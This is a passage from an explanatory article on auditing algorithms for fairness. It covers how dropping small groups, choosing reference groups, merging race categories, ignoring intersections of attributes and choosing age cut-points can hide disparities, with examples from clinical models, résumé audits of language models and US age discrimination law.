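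S makes up 1.7% of the applicants in the example, so an auditor could omit its ratio of 0.48. The lowest remaining ratio would be Q's 0.76. If the auditor also used R as the reference group, the lowest would be 0.83, and every remaining group would pass. The published figures would still include S's selection rate of 32%, but a reader who looked only at the ratios would not see how low it was.

Auditors usually leave out a small group because its rate is unreliable, but reliability depends mainly on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. The 2% threshold would exclude a category of 19,000 people from an audit of a million applicants, even though that is enough for a precise estimate, and would keep a category of 10 people in an audit of 500. A minimum count would work better. For a group below the minimum, the auditor can still report the rate with a wide margin of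 error and state that there is too little data to tell whether there is a gap.

### Choosing a reference group

Many analysts compare every group with one fixed reference group, often the largest. In the example, this reduces the number of gaps to check from six to three, but the gaps left unchecked can be larger than those checked. If every group is within 5 percentage points of the reference group, two of them can still be 10 points apart. P and Q are both within the four-fifths limit relative to R, yet Q's rate is only 76% of P's.

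Comparing every group with the highest-rate group avoids this, because it always includes the largest gap. But the highest rate may belong to a tiny group. Suppose the example had a fifth group, T, and the tool selected eight of its 10 applicants. T's rate of 80% would become the benchmark, and R would fail with a ratio of 0.75, even though its 1,000 applicants are two thirds of the total. If the tool had selected six people from T instead of eight, P would still be the benchmark and R would pass at 0.91.

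A third option is to compare each group with the whole data set, as many formal definitions of fairness do. The whole includes the group itself, which shrinks the gap. If a group makes up a share w of the data, then

m(G) − m(all) = (1 − w) × (m(G) − m(everyone else))

If a group with 90% of the data differs from everyone else by 20 points, it differs from the whole dataset by only 2 points, while the remaining 10% differ from the whole dataset by 18. An analyst who allows each group a 5-point margin from the whole would therefore pass the large group and fail the small one, although both results reflect the same 20-point gap.

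Comparing each group with everyone else removes the shrinkage, but "everyone else" is a merged group, so differences within it can cancel out. The ratio of 0.99 in the example came from this comparison.

If an audit publishes the number of people and the rate for every group, readers can calculate whichever comparison they need. The choice of reference still matters for a pass-or-fail rule, and an analyst who makes that choice after seeing the results can often decide the verdict.

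### Summarising many gaps in one number

Analysts who compare several models, or track one model over time, often want a single number. The summaries below use the applicants in the example.

| Summary | All four groups | S dropped | P, Q and S merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap (highest rate minus lowest) | 34 points | 16 points | 0.8 points |
| Average distance from the overall rate, each group counted equally | 11.0 points | 5.4 points | 0.4 points |
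| Average distance from the overall rate, each person counted equally | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Standard deviation, each person counted equally | 5.5 points | 4.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Rate of the worst-off group | 32% | 50% | 59.2% |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it gives large gaps extra weight while remaining in percentage points.

The choice of weights matters a great deal here. S's rate is 28 points below the overall rate, but S contains so few people that it adds only about half a point to the average that counts each person equally. That average describes the typical applicant. Someone who wants to know whether any group fares badly needs the largest gap or the worst-off group's rate.

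These two measures can also miss differences between groups. The largest gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates, so it would stay at 34 points if Q's rate rose from 50% to 60%. The worst-off group's rate would be 32% whether the others had rates of 33% or 90%. The largest gap also cannot shrink when an analyst splits groups further, at least for metrics that are averages over people, and chance variation in small groups tends to increase it. The largest gap among 26 groups is therefore not directly comparable with the largest gap among four.

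Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, made most of the choices described so far. They studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer in Southern California and tested four models that predict whether the cancer will return. They merged Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients into one group of 490, dropped the "multiracial or other" category because it was small, and defined racial bias as the difference between the best and worst results among the four remaining groups.

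That difference can reveal little, as two of their models show. The false negative rate is the share of patients with a recurrence whom the model had classed as low risk.

| Group | False negative rate without race as a predictor | False negative rate with race as a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic White | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black or African American | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% |
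| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Largest gap | 8.9 points | 7.6 points |

Adding race as a predictor barely changed the largest gap, but it more than doubled the estimated rate for White patients and cut the rate for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients by more than four fifths. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the models treated the groups similarly.

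The model that Khor and colleagues fitted separately to each group had the smallest gap in false negative rates, at 1.2 points, but the largest gap in false positive rates, at 24.1 points. Even the 1.2 is doubtful, because it falls outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 13.1. This can happen because the largest gap between groups is never negative, so when researchers resample the data to measure uncertainty, chance differences between groups widen the gap far more often than they narrow it.

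### How much coarse race categories conceal in an emergency department

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of merging categories in records of 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of one Boston hospital. Patients reported their own race, either as a broad category such as "Asian" or as a more specific one such as "Asian – Chinese". The records contained four coarse groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) and 26 finer, or "granular", ones.

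Patients who gave only a broad category accounted for 92% of visits by White patients, 83% by Black patients, 39% by Asian patients and 9% by Hispanic patients. Movva and colleagues put these patients in their own fine-grained groups, so "Asian, not specified" is a group alongside Chinese, Indian, Korean and Southeast Asian.

They examined predictions of three outcomes:

- admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits
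- a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%)
- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of leaving it (about 3%)

They tested two existing clinical scores that combine age and vital signs, and three logistic regression models that they trained themselves, one for each outcome. For each of these five risk scores, they computed the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high if a model finds most of the patients who have the outcome without flagging many who do not.

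Movva and colleagues first checked whether any fine group differed significantly from the coarse group that contained it, after correcting for the number of tests. For the trained models, they compared three outcomes, four metrics and four coarse groups, and at least one fine group differed in 34 of the 48 combinations. The false positive rate varied within every coarse group for every outcome, while AUC varied in only 6 of its 12 combinations. For predicting admission, the model's AUPRC was lower for Mexican, Colombian and South American patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and higher for Salvadoran patients. Brazilian patients had worse results than White patients overall on all three outcomes.

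They then compared the variation between coarse groups with the variation inside them. The variation between coarse groups was the standard deviation of a metric across the four groups. The variation inside them was the standard deviation across the fine groups in each coarse group, averaged over the four. The variation inside coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and metric, and in some it was more than twice as large.

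This comparison weights every group equally, whereas the law of total variance, used earlier in the lending example, weights each group by its size. The 250 Cuban patients therefore influence the Hispanic figure as much as the 4,169 Puerto Ricans do. Among White patients, the fine groups with a specific label account for only 8% of visits, so weighting by size would give them little influence. The study shows that fine groups often differ more from one another than the coarse groups do, but it does not show that most patients belong to a group for which the coarse figure is badly wrong.

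Small groups have noisier estimates, which alone could have made the variation inside coarse groups look larger. To test this, Movva and colleagues randomly shrank the coarse groups until their average size matched that of the fine groups, then repeated the comparison. The estimates for the coarse groups became less certain, but the variation between them was still smaller than the variation inside them for the same nine pairs. This is good evidence that noise does not account for the result, although matching only the average size may not remove the problem entirely. Groups of 100 and 1,900 people have an average size of 1,000, but the estimate for the smaller one is much noisier than for a group of 1,000. There was also no significant correlation between group size and any of the four performance metrics for admission and critical outcomes.

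Differences in the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs, explain part of the variation between groups. Across the 26 groups, the correlations of AUPRC and both error rates with the base rate were between 0.56 and 0.88. Some link is inevitable for AUPRC, because a model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate. Brazilian patients were admitted to hospital less often than White patients overall. The admission model missed more of the Brazilian patients who were admitted and falsely flagged fewer of those who were not. Even the best possible predictor can have different error rates when base rates differ, so these gaps do not prove that the models were at fault.

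AUC also varied within coarse groups and was not correlated with base rates, so base rates cannot explain all of the variation. Movva and colleagues found that the fine groups differed in their medical conditions and in how those conditions related to the outcomes. For example, in three of the four coarse groups, patients to whom triage nurses gave the same severity rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, had different risks of a critical outcome depending on their fine group.

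All the data come from one hospital, so the results for particular groups may not hold elsewhere. Colombian patients in Boston may differ from Colombian patients in Miami in age, income or health. Movva and colleagues suggest that data from several hospitals could show larger disparities. The more general result, that variation within four broad categories can be as large as variation between them, is based on many groups and metrics, so it is less likely to depend on the city.

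### The official race categories that analysts inherit

Movva and colleagues could compare fine-grained groups only because the hospital had recorded them. In the United States, the categories in most official data come from a federal standard. The government adopted it in 1977, revised it in 1997 to let people choose more than one race, and revised it again in 2024 (Grossi, 2026, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*).

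OMB's 2024 standard has seven minimum categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African, Pacific Islander (which includes Native Hawaiians), and American Indian (which includes Alaska Natives). It replaces the separate questions about race and Hispanic origin with a single question, and OMB encourages people to select every option that applies. In most cases, agencies must also collect more detail than the seven categories provide, which would make comparisons like the one in Boston possible in more data sets. Michigan Public reports that some researchers fear the single question will blur the distinction between race and ethnicity and obscure Afro-Latinos in the statistics.

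The 2024 standard remains in force, but agencies have been slow to adopt it. In September 2025 OMB moved the deadline for using the new categories from March 2029 to September 2029. In March 2026 OMB gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans for the change. Some agencies have already revised their surveys, but in May 2026 the Census Bureau halted plans to revise its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027.

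For some years, data from different agencies will use different categories. An analyst who combines them must either count people who chose "Middle Eastern or North African" on a new form as "White", as the old forms did, or leave out the data from the old forms. Merging the categories hides any gap that affects this group, and leaving out the old data reduces the sample.

Some of the data may become unavailable. In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed rules that would restrict demographic questions on the census, and described race as an "immaterial" characteristic for counting people. Under the proposal, the 2030 census would not ask about race or ethnicity, for the first time since the census began in 1790. Contreras notes that the bureau could still ask about them in other surveys or take the information from government records. Civil rights advocates object that officials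 would then decide how to classify people, instead of letting people classify themselves.

New York City's audit rules refer to the EEO-1 report, in which companies give the race and sex of their workers. According to Grossi, these reports cover about 50 million employees. The EEOC (2026) proposed ending the report in July 2026 and voted on 8 December to drop the requirement, as the Associated Press reported in *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

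## Combinations of attributes

Grouping people by race alone puts men and women together, and grouping them by gender alone puts people of every race together. Both groupings are coarser than one that uses race and gender together, so differences within their groups can average out, as they can within "Asian" or "other". Researchers call a group defined by two or more attributes, such as Black men, an intersectional group.

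### How opposite effects cancel

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. A population is half Black and half white, and half men and half women. Race and gender are independent, so each combination makes up a quarter of the population. A model selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
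|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The race and gender gaps are both zero, but the gap between Black men and Black women is 100 percentage points, the largest possible. The same can happen with error rates. If half the people in each combination are qualified, the model's true positive rate is 50% for each race and each gender, but either 100% or 0% for each combination.

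When the four combinations are equally common, any set of four rates can take the form

rate = m ± r ± g ± i

where m is the overall rate, r is half the race gap and g is half the gender gap. The last term, i, is the interaction, which measures how far the effect of race depends on gender. It has one sign for Black men and white women and the opposite sign for Black women and white men. Averaging the two Black groups therefore cancels both g and i, and averaging the two groups of men cancels r and i. The variance across the four combinations is r² + g² + i². A comparison by race captures only r², a comparison by gender captures only g², and neither captures i². In the example r and g are zero and i is 50 points.

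A very high or very low overall rate limits how large a hidden interaction can be, just as it limits differences inside any merged group, but the harm can still be serious. If a hiring tool selects 10% of each race and each gender, the selection rates for combinations of race and gender can be 0% and 20%. The gap is only 20 points, but half the applicants have no chance of being selected.

Checking every pair of attributes may not be enough either. Suppose a model selects people who have exactly one, or all three, of these traits: being Black, being a woman, and being over 40. If the eight combinations of race (Black or white), sex, and age group are equally common, the model selects half of Black women, half of white men, and half of every other group defined by two of the attributes. Only a split by all three shows that it selects everyone in four of the combinations and no one in the other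 four. New York City's bias audits cover combinations of sex with race and ethnicity, so they could not detect this pattern.

### Checking many groups at once

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for a plausible European audit with three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, before adding age.

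An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Any model that makes mistakes treats one group badly, namely the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fixed family of rules can describe using the protected attributes. One such family consists of traits joined by "and", such as "Black and female and over 40". A model satisfies their definition of subgroup fairness if, for every group G in the family,

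(G's share of the population) × |m(G) − m(all)| ≤ γ

where m(G) is the selection rate in G, m(all) is the overall rate and γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. In the example above, each combination has a share of 0.25 and differs from the overall rate by 0.5, so the weighted gap is 0.125. The model fails at any tolerance below that. For false positive rates, the share counts only people for whom the outcome does not occur.

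Weighting by share makes the gaps easier to estimate. In a sample of n people, the standard error of a group's rate p is about √(p(1 − p) / (n × share)), which is very large for tiny groups. Multiplying by the share changes this error to √(share × p(1 − p) / n), which gets smaller as the group shrinks. Kearns and colleagues prove that a single sample can give accurate estimates of the weighted gaps for every group in the family at once, as long as the sample is large enough for the complexity of the rules that define the groups.

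Finding the worst-treated group is a separate difficulty. With a few attributes, an analyst can compute every group's rate. With too many groups to list, the analyst has to search, and Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially equivalent to agnostic learning, a standard problem in machine learning. Agnostic learning means finding a rule that predicts a label better than chance, without assuming that any rule predicts it perfectly. In an audit, the label is the model's decision and the rule may use only the protected attributes.

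The two problems match because a group with an unusual selection rate helps to predict who gets selected. In the example, the rule "the model selects Black men and nobody else" is correct for 75% of people, while guessing would be correct for 50%. Conversely, if a rule predicts decisions better than chance, either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out must have an unusual selection rate.

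Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm solves this learning problem in every case, even for rules as simple as traits joined by "and". The same is therefore true of auditing. But methods such as logistic regression often learn good rules in practice, and an auditor can use them to look for badly treated groups. Kearns and colleagues did so with linear regression on a crime data set with 18 protected attributes. The auditor can directly check the rate of any group the search finds, but a badly treated group may still exist if the search finds none.

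### The objection to weighting by size

Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weighting lowers the standard of fairness for small groups. In their example, a model is right 15% of the time for one group and 85% overall, a gap of 0.70. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If it makes up 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14 (misprinted in the paper as 0.014). With a tolerance of 0.01, the model passes in the first case and fails in the second, although it serves the group equally badly in both. A group whose share of the data is below the tolerance has no protection, because the unweighted gap cannot exceed 1.

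These figures keep overall accuracy fixed at 85%, but it would fall as the group's share grew. If the model's accuracy for everyone else stayed at about 86%, overall accuracy would drop to 72% and the weighted gap would be 0.11 instead of 0.14, which is still about 16 times the original value.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that because disadvantaged groups are often small and under-represented in data sets, the weighting allows the most unfairness towards the people whom fairness rules are meant to protect. They add that it discourages developers from collecting more data on a small group, since a larger share of the data set makes it harder for the same model to pass. An auditor can avoid this incentive by using the group's share of the population as the weight, as Kearns and colleagues do, even when the data set contains extra members of the group. But a group that makes up 1% of the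 population would still have very little protection.

Kearns and colleagues correctly argue that a definition must tolerate some gap, and must let the auditor ignore some very small groups, because no finite sample could otherwise verify it. But this does not justify using a group's share of the data set, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. New York City's 2% threshold has the same problem. If the observed accuracy is 15%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points for a group of 10,000 and about 22 points for a group of 10, yet the weighted definition allows both the same gap if each makes up 1% of its data set. Himmelreich and colleagues instead propose hypothesis tests that depend on the number of people.

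The weighted gap is a useful measure of how many people a disparity affects. In a population of 100,000, a weighted gap of 0.007 means that 700 more members of the group would receive correct predictions if the model were as accurate for them as it is overall. But like an average that counts each person equally, the weighted gap can be small even when one group fares very badly.

### What single-attribute results can bound

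Separate results for race and gender can put an upper limit on the gaps between combinations of the two, but only with further information. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) show that the ratios of rates for separate attributes multiply if the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. Suppose both conditions hold, the selection rate for men is 1.1 times that for women, and the rate for white people is 1.2 times that for Black people. The highest rate for any combination is then 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 times the lowest.

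Independence in the population is not enough. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, race and gender are independent, but the model selects all Black men and white women and nobody else. Among selected people, knowing someone's race therefore reveals their gender. Multiplying the separate ratios gives 1 × 1 = 1, but the true selection rates are 100% for those two groups and 0% for the others. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet both conditions.

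They also prove a weaker result that does not require independence. Choose a decision at random, in proportion to how often the model makes it, and then choose two people independently from among those who received it. Compare how likely the decision is for each person's intersectional group, and take the logarithm of the ratio, ignoring its sign. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the result is no larger than

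(sum of the largest log ratios for the separate attributes) + 2√2 × s / √δ

where s measures how far the attributes are from independence.

This bound is often loose. If δ is 5%, the added term is about 12.6 × s. Even when s is only 0.1, the bound allows a ratio 3.5 times as large as the separate results suggest, and up to 5% of comparisons may exceed it. Computing s also requires joint data on the attributes, so a reader who has only separate published tables for race and gender cannot use the result.

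Molina and Loiseau note that, in earlier experiments on several classifiers and data sets, unfairness across combinations of attributes was sometimes unrelated to unfairness on single attributes, sometimes correlated with it and sometimes equal to it. Whether combinations matter therefore has to be measured for each model.

### Résumé audits in which the combination mattered

Much of the recent evidence comes from audits of language models that screen job applicants. Researchers give a model fictitious résumés and vary the name or explicit label that indicates race and gender. The qualifications are identical or randomly assigned, so a systematic difference in scores reflects the model's response to the name or label.

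*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024; later published in *PNAS Nexus*) reports how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers drew each résumé's work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and added a name associated with a race and gender. The table gives the estimated score differences from white men, and its averages weight men and women equally.

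| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.112 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.038 |
| Black minus white | −0.303 | +0.156 | −0.074 |

The race-only estimate is −0.074, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level even with 361,000 résumés. An analyst who tested only race would probably have reported finding no race gap. Among men, however, the penalty for Black applicants is four times as large and significant (p < 0.001), while the gap among women favors Black applicants.

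Merging the other three groups is even more misleading. An and colleagues compared white men with everyone else and found that everyone else scored 0.099 points higher on average, even though Black men scored lower than white men.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. An employer that hired everyone who scored at least 80 would hire about 35% of candidates. Compared with white men, the chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. If the four groups were the same size, the lowest hiring rate would be about 0.91 times the highest, so the model would pass the four-fifths rule even when each combination of race and gender is treated as a separate group.

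*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), An and colleagues' summary for a general audience, covers four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

Other audits also found that Black men fared badly, but their results for women differed. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that discrimination in simulated résumé screening was especially marked for Black men. In an experiment described by the University of Washington, three language models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's. A race-only comparison would have revealed a problem here, but not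 its full extent for Black men. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit with 42 prompt templates in which Black women received the least favourable advice.

The group that fares worst can change between two versions of the same product. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested 13 models from eight AI platforms on three résumés, using names that suggested Black, Hispanic or white men or women. The table shows how three of the models scored a résumé for a human resources job, compared with the same résumé without a name.

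| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +2.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Black men | −6.4 | −5.3 | 0.0 |
| Hispanic women | +0.7 | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| Hispanic men | +0.8 | −3.3 | 0.0 |
| White women | +1.8 | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| White men | −1.6 | −14.9 | 0.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro marked down Black men most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked down white men most. The Pro model's penalty was 6.4 points for Black men but would be 2.2 points for Black candidates as a whole, averaged over gender. Both Gemini models showed a statistically significant interaction between race and gender on this résumé (p = 0.029 and p = 0.023). This evidence is weak because Webster did not correct for the number of tests, and with 13 models and three résumés, chance alone would produce about two such results.

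Grok 3 appears perfectly fair in the table, both for each attribute and for every combination, but it scored résumés that Webster submitted for the wrong jobs nearly as high as matching ones. For the human resources job, it gave the matching résumé 92, one written for a fraud-prevention job 92 and one written for a finance job 89. GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. A model that gives nearly everyone the same score will produce a null finding under any grouping, even if it assesses no one properly.

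### Audits in which combinations added little

In other audits, the results for combinations are close to what one would predict from each attribute separately. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, tested 18 models on applications for credit, jobs and rental housing. Each application stated the person's race, gender, age, citizenship and education, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times in each setting, for a total of 17,280 ratings. White men without degrees had the lowest average in all three settings, and Black women with degrees had the highest.

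| Difference in rating (0–100 scale) | Credit | Hiring | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Black minus white | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Degree minus no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Sum of the three | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Black women with degrees minus white men without | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

The gap between the two extreme groups almost equals the sum of the gaps for the individual attributes. Pairs of attributes could still interact, because those interactions would affect both extreme groups equally and cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. But the attributes' separate effects also predict each group's average rating to within about 0.15 points in all three settings, so any such interactions must be small or largely offset one another for these groups.

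Chupilkin argues that broad racial or gender comparisons can obscure the position of white men without degrees. Each comparison understates how far behind they are, but the gaps don't cancel out as they do in the example from Kearns and colleagues. A reader who had the separate gaps for race, gender and education could add them up and predict the result. The averages pool 18 models, however, so interactions with opposite signs in different models could still cancel out.

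Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found no significant interaction between race and gender. They had six small models play job seekers of four races and two genders and rate their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. Some advertisements used inclusive language, and others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can signal that outsiders are unwelcome. The exclusionary wording reduced interest most among Black personas, whether female (6.80) or male (6.78). Gender differences within each race were at most 0.16 points, and the interaction tests for the two types of wording gave p = 0.62 and p = 0.21.

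This result applies to models playing applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also had the models play recruiters, but varied race and gender in separate experiments, so they could not test for an interaction in that role. A non-significant result is also weaker evidence against an interaction than against a single gap. With four groups of equal size, the difference between the race gaps for men and women has twice the standard error of the overall race gap, so detecting an interaction of the same size as the overall gap takes about four times as much data.

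*Small Changes, Big Impact*, a 2026 audit, offers further evidence that one attribute can dominate. It removed names from résumés but left subtle cultural markers associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. Ethnicity largely determined how the models ranked these eight groups. When the models compared résumés in pairs, Indian candidates ranked worst, and gender made almost no difference to their average ranks, which were between 6.58 and 6.64. When the models scored and shortlisted candidates instead, Malay women came last.

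Some audits collect the data needed to examine combinations but report only single-attribute results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or white person. Its gender test included Black men, Black women, white men and white women in each set of applications, but the paper reported only the overall gap between men and women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. The same two results could occur if a Black name helped men and hurt women, or the reverse, and the existing data could show whether this happened.

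Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, likewise found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Models could favour each of these groups on average and still disadvantage non-white men, as An and colleagues found for Black men.

### How the task and the job affect the result

The format of an audit can change its outcome as much as the choice of groups can. GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for scores, but favoured men by 1.92 percentage points when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer. The two audits also used different résumés and prompts, so the format may not be the only cause.

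*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) measured the effect of format within one study of hiring, lending and medical triage. When models ranked applications, appearing first in the list had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which attributes the work to Vohra and Ravikiran. For hiring, the researchers collected enough extra data to conclude that any penalty was no larger than 0.052 places in the ranking, a much stronger claim than a non-significant result would support.

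An attribute's effect can also depend on features of the job. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models acted as recruiters, women scored 0.13 points below men for advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", but 0.42 points above men for advertisements with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Averaged over both types, women scored only about 0.15 points higher. The audit could therefore have found an advantage for men, an advantage for women or almost no difference, depending on which advertisements it included.

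Data on real applicants show a similar effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined an algorithm's recommendations separately for each position and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.32%. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications, about a quarter of their total, to positions with adverse impact against them, and Asian applicants submitted 115,317 to positions with adverse impact against them. Combining positions into broad occupational groups hid the adverse impact in every group except architecture and engineering. If the algorithm had recommended these applications at the same rate as those from the most-selected racial group, it would have recommended 11,513 more from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

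## Continuous attributes: age, income and skin tone

Age, income and skin tone have no natural groups, so an analyst comparing groups has to choose cut-points, the values that separate them. A split at age 40 puts a 39-year-old with the 20-year-olds rather than the 40-year-olds. If treatment varies with age within these groups, the variation can average out, just as it can within a merged racial category.

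### How the position of a cut-point changes the result

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which employees to promote, and the employees fall into four age bands of equal size.

| Age | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 40% |
| 30–39 | 60% |
| 40–49 | 70% |
| 50 and over | 30% |

If the employer splits them at 40, the approval rate is 50% in both groups: (40% + 60%) / 2 for the younger employees and (70% + 30%) / 2 for the older ones. Yet the model approves people in their forties more than twice as often as people aged 50 and over.

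The result depends on the choice of cut-points. The last column below shows how much of the variance across the four bands lies between the groups, calculated using the law of total variance.

| Cut-points | Approval rates, youngest group first | Largest gap | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50%, 50% | 0 points | 0% |
| 30 | 40%, 53.3% | 13.3 points | 13% |
| 50 | 56.7%, 30% | 26.7 points | 53% |
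| 30 and 40 | 40%, 60%, 50% | 20 points | 20% |
| 40 and 50 | 50%, 70%, 30% | 40 points | 80% |
| 30 and 50 | 40%, 65%, 30% | 35 points | 95% |

Adding groups does not always capture more of the variance. A single cut-point at 50 captures 53% of it, while two cut-points at 30 and 40 capture only 20%, because they put the bands with the highest and lowest rates in the same group. The best pair of cut-points also depends on the measure, since cutting at 40 and 50 gives the largest gap but cutting at 30 and 50 captures more of the variance.

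### The cut-point at 40 in US law

The employer in the example would have a good reason to split at 40. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over, and a statistical case under the Act ordinarily compares that whole group with everyone younger.

In *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers Corp* (1996), a company had fired a 56-year-old man and replaced him with a 40-year-old. A lower court rejected the fired man's claim because his replacement also belonged to the protected group. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that the Act bans discrimination because of age and that the line at 40 only determines whom the Act protects. Replacing a 40-year-old with a 39-year-old crosses that line, but it is no stronger evidence of age discrimination than replacing a 56-year-old with a 40-year-old.

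O'Connor's case was about deliberate discrimination. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017), the Third Circuit applied the same reasoning to disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than another. The company laid off about 100 salaried employees in March 2009, and several who were over 50 sued. The company replied that employees over 40, as a class, had kept their jobs at a higher rate than younger ones. The court allowed the plaintiffs to compare employees of 50 and over with everyone younger, because including people in their forties in the older group "washes out the statistical evidence of a disparity".

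It relied partly on *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 case about a written test for promotion that Black employees failed more often than white employees. Connecticut argued that it had still promoted Black employees at a higher overall rate than white employees. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, because the law protects individuals and those who failed the test gained nothing from the promotion of others.

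The Third Circuit also observed that averaging across a group most easily hides harm to its oldest workers. If people over 60 are a tenth of a company's employees aged 40 and over, a drop of 40 percentage points in their approval rate lowers the whole group's rate by only 4 points.

Three other federal appeals courts had ruled the other way: the Second Circuit in 1989, the Sixth in 1991 (in a decision that does not bind later courts) and the Eighth in 1999. The Second Circuit objected that any plaintiff could use their own age as the lower limit of a subgroup. The Eighth Circuit added that employers would have to equalise results across a virtually infinite number of age groups.

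The Second Circuit's objection has statistical merit, since someone who tries many cut-points and reports the most striking one will often find a gap due to chance. The Third Circuit accepted that this can invalidate the usual significance tests, but thought trial judges could address the problem when deciding which evidence to admit. An expert can justify the cut-points independently of the data and check whether the result holds at others. The Third Circuit sent the case back for a hearing on, among other things, whether the plaintiffs' analysis was sound even though their expert had not corrected for the number of tests. It also ruled that plaintiffs may set a lower age limit for a subgroup but no upper one, so a claim on behalf of everyone over 50 can proceed but one for people aged 50 to 55 cannot.

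In the promotion example, the ruling would let employees over 50 rely on the gap between their 30% approval rate and the 56.7% rate for everyone younger. A court that allowed only a comparison split at age 40 would find a 50% approval rate in both groups. The model also approves employees under 30 less often than those in their thirties and forties, but neither approach would help them because the Act does not protect them.

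The courts remain divided, as *Subgroup Analysis in Disparate Impact Age Discrimination Cases* (McAllister, 2019) describes. According to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, in 2018 the Seventh Circuit applied reasoning similar to the Third Circuit's, and in 2023 a federal court in California did the same when it allowed a claim on behalf of Twitter employees aged 50 and over.

A separate dispute is whether job applicants, who matter more than employees for automated hiring tools, can bring disparate-impact claims under the Act. Constangy's *No "disparate impact" claim for older applicants, court says* reports that the full Seventh Circuit ruled 8 to 4 that only employees can. The same question has come up in a suit against Workday, whose AI tools allegedly screened out older applicants. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that Workday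 asked a judge to dismiss the suit and that AARP's charitable arm urged the judge to refuse.

### When the output only rises or only falls

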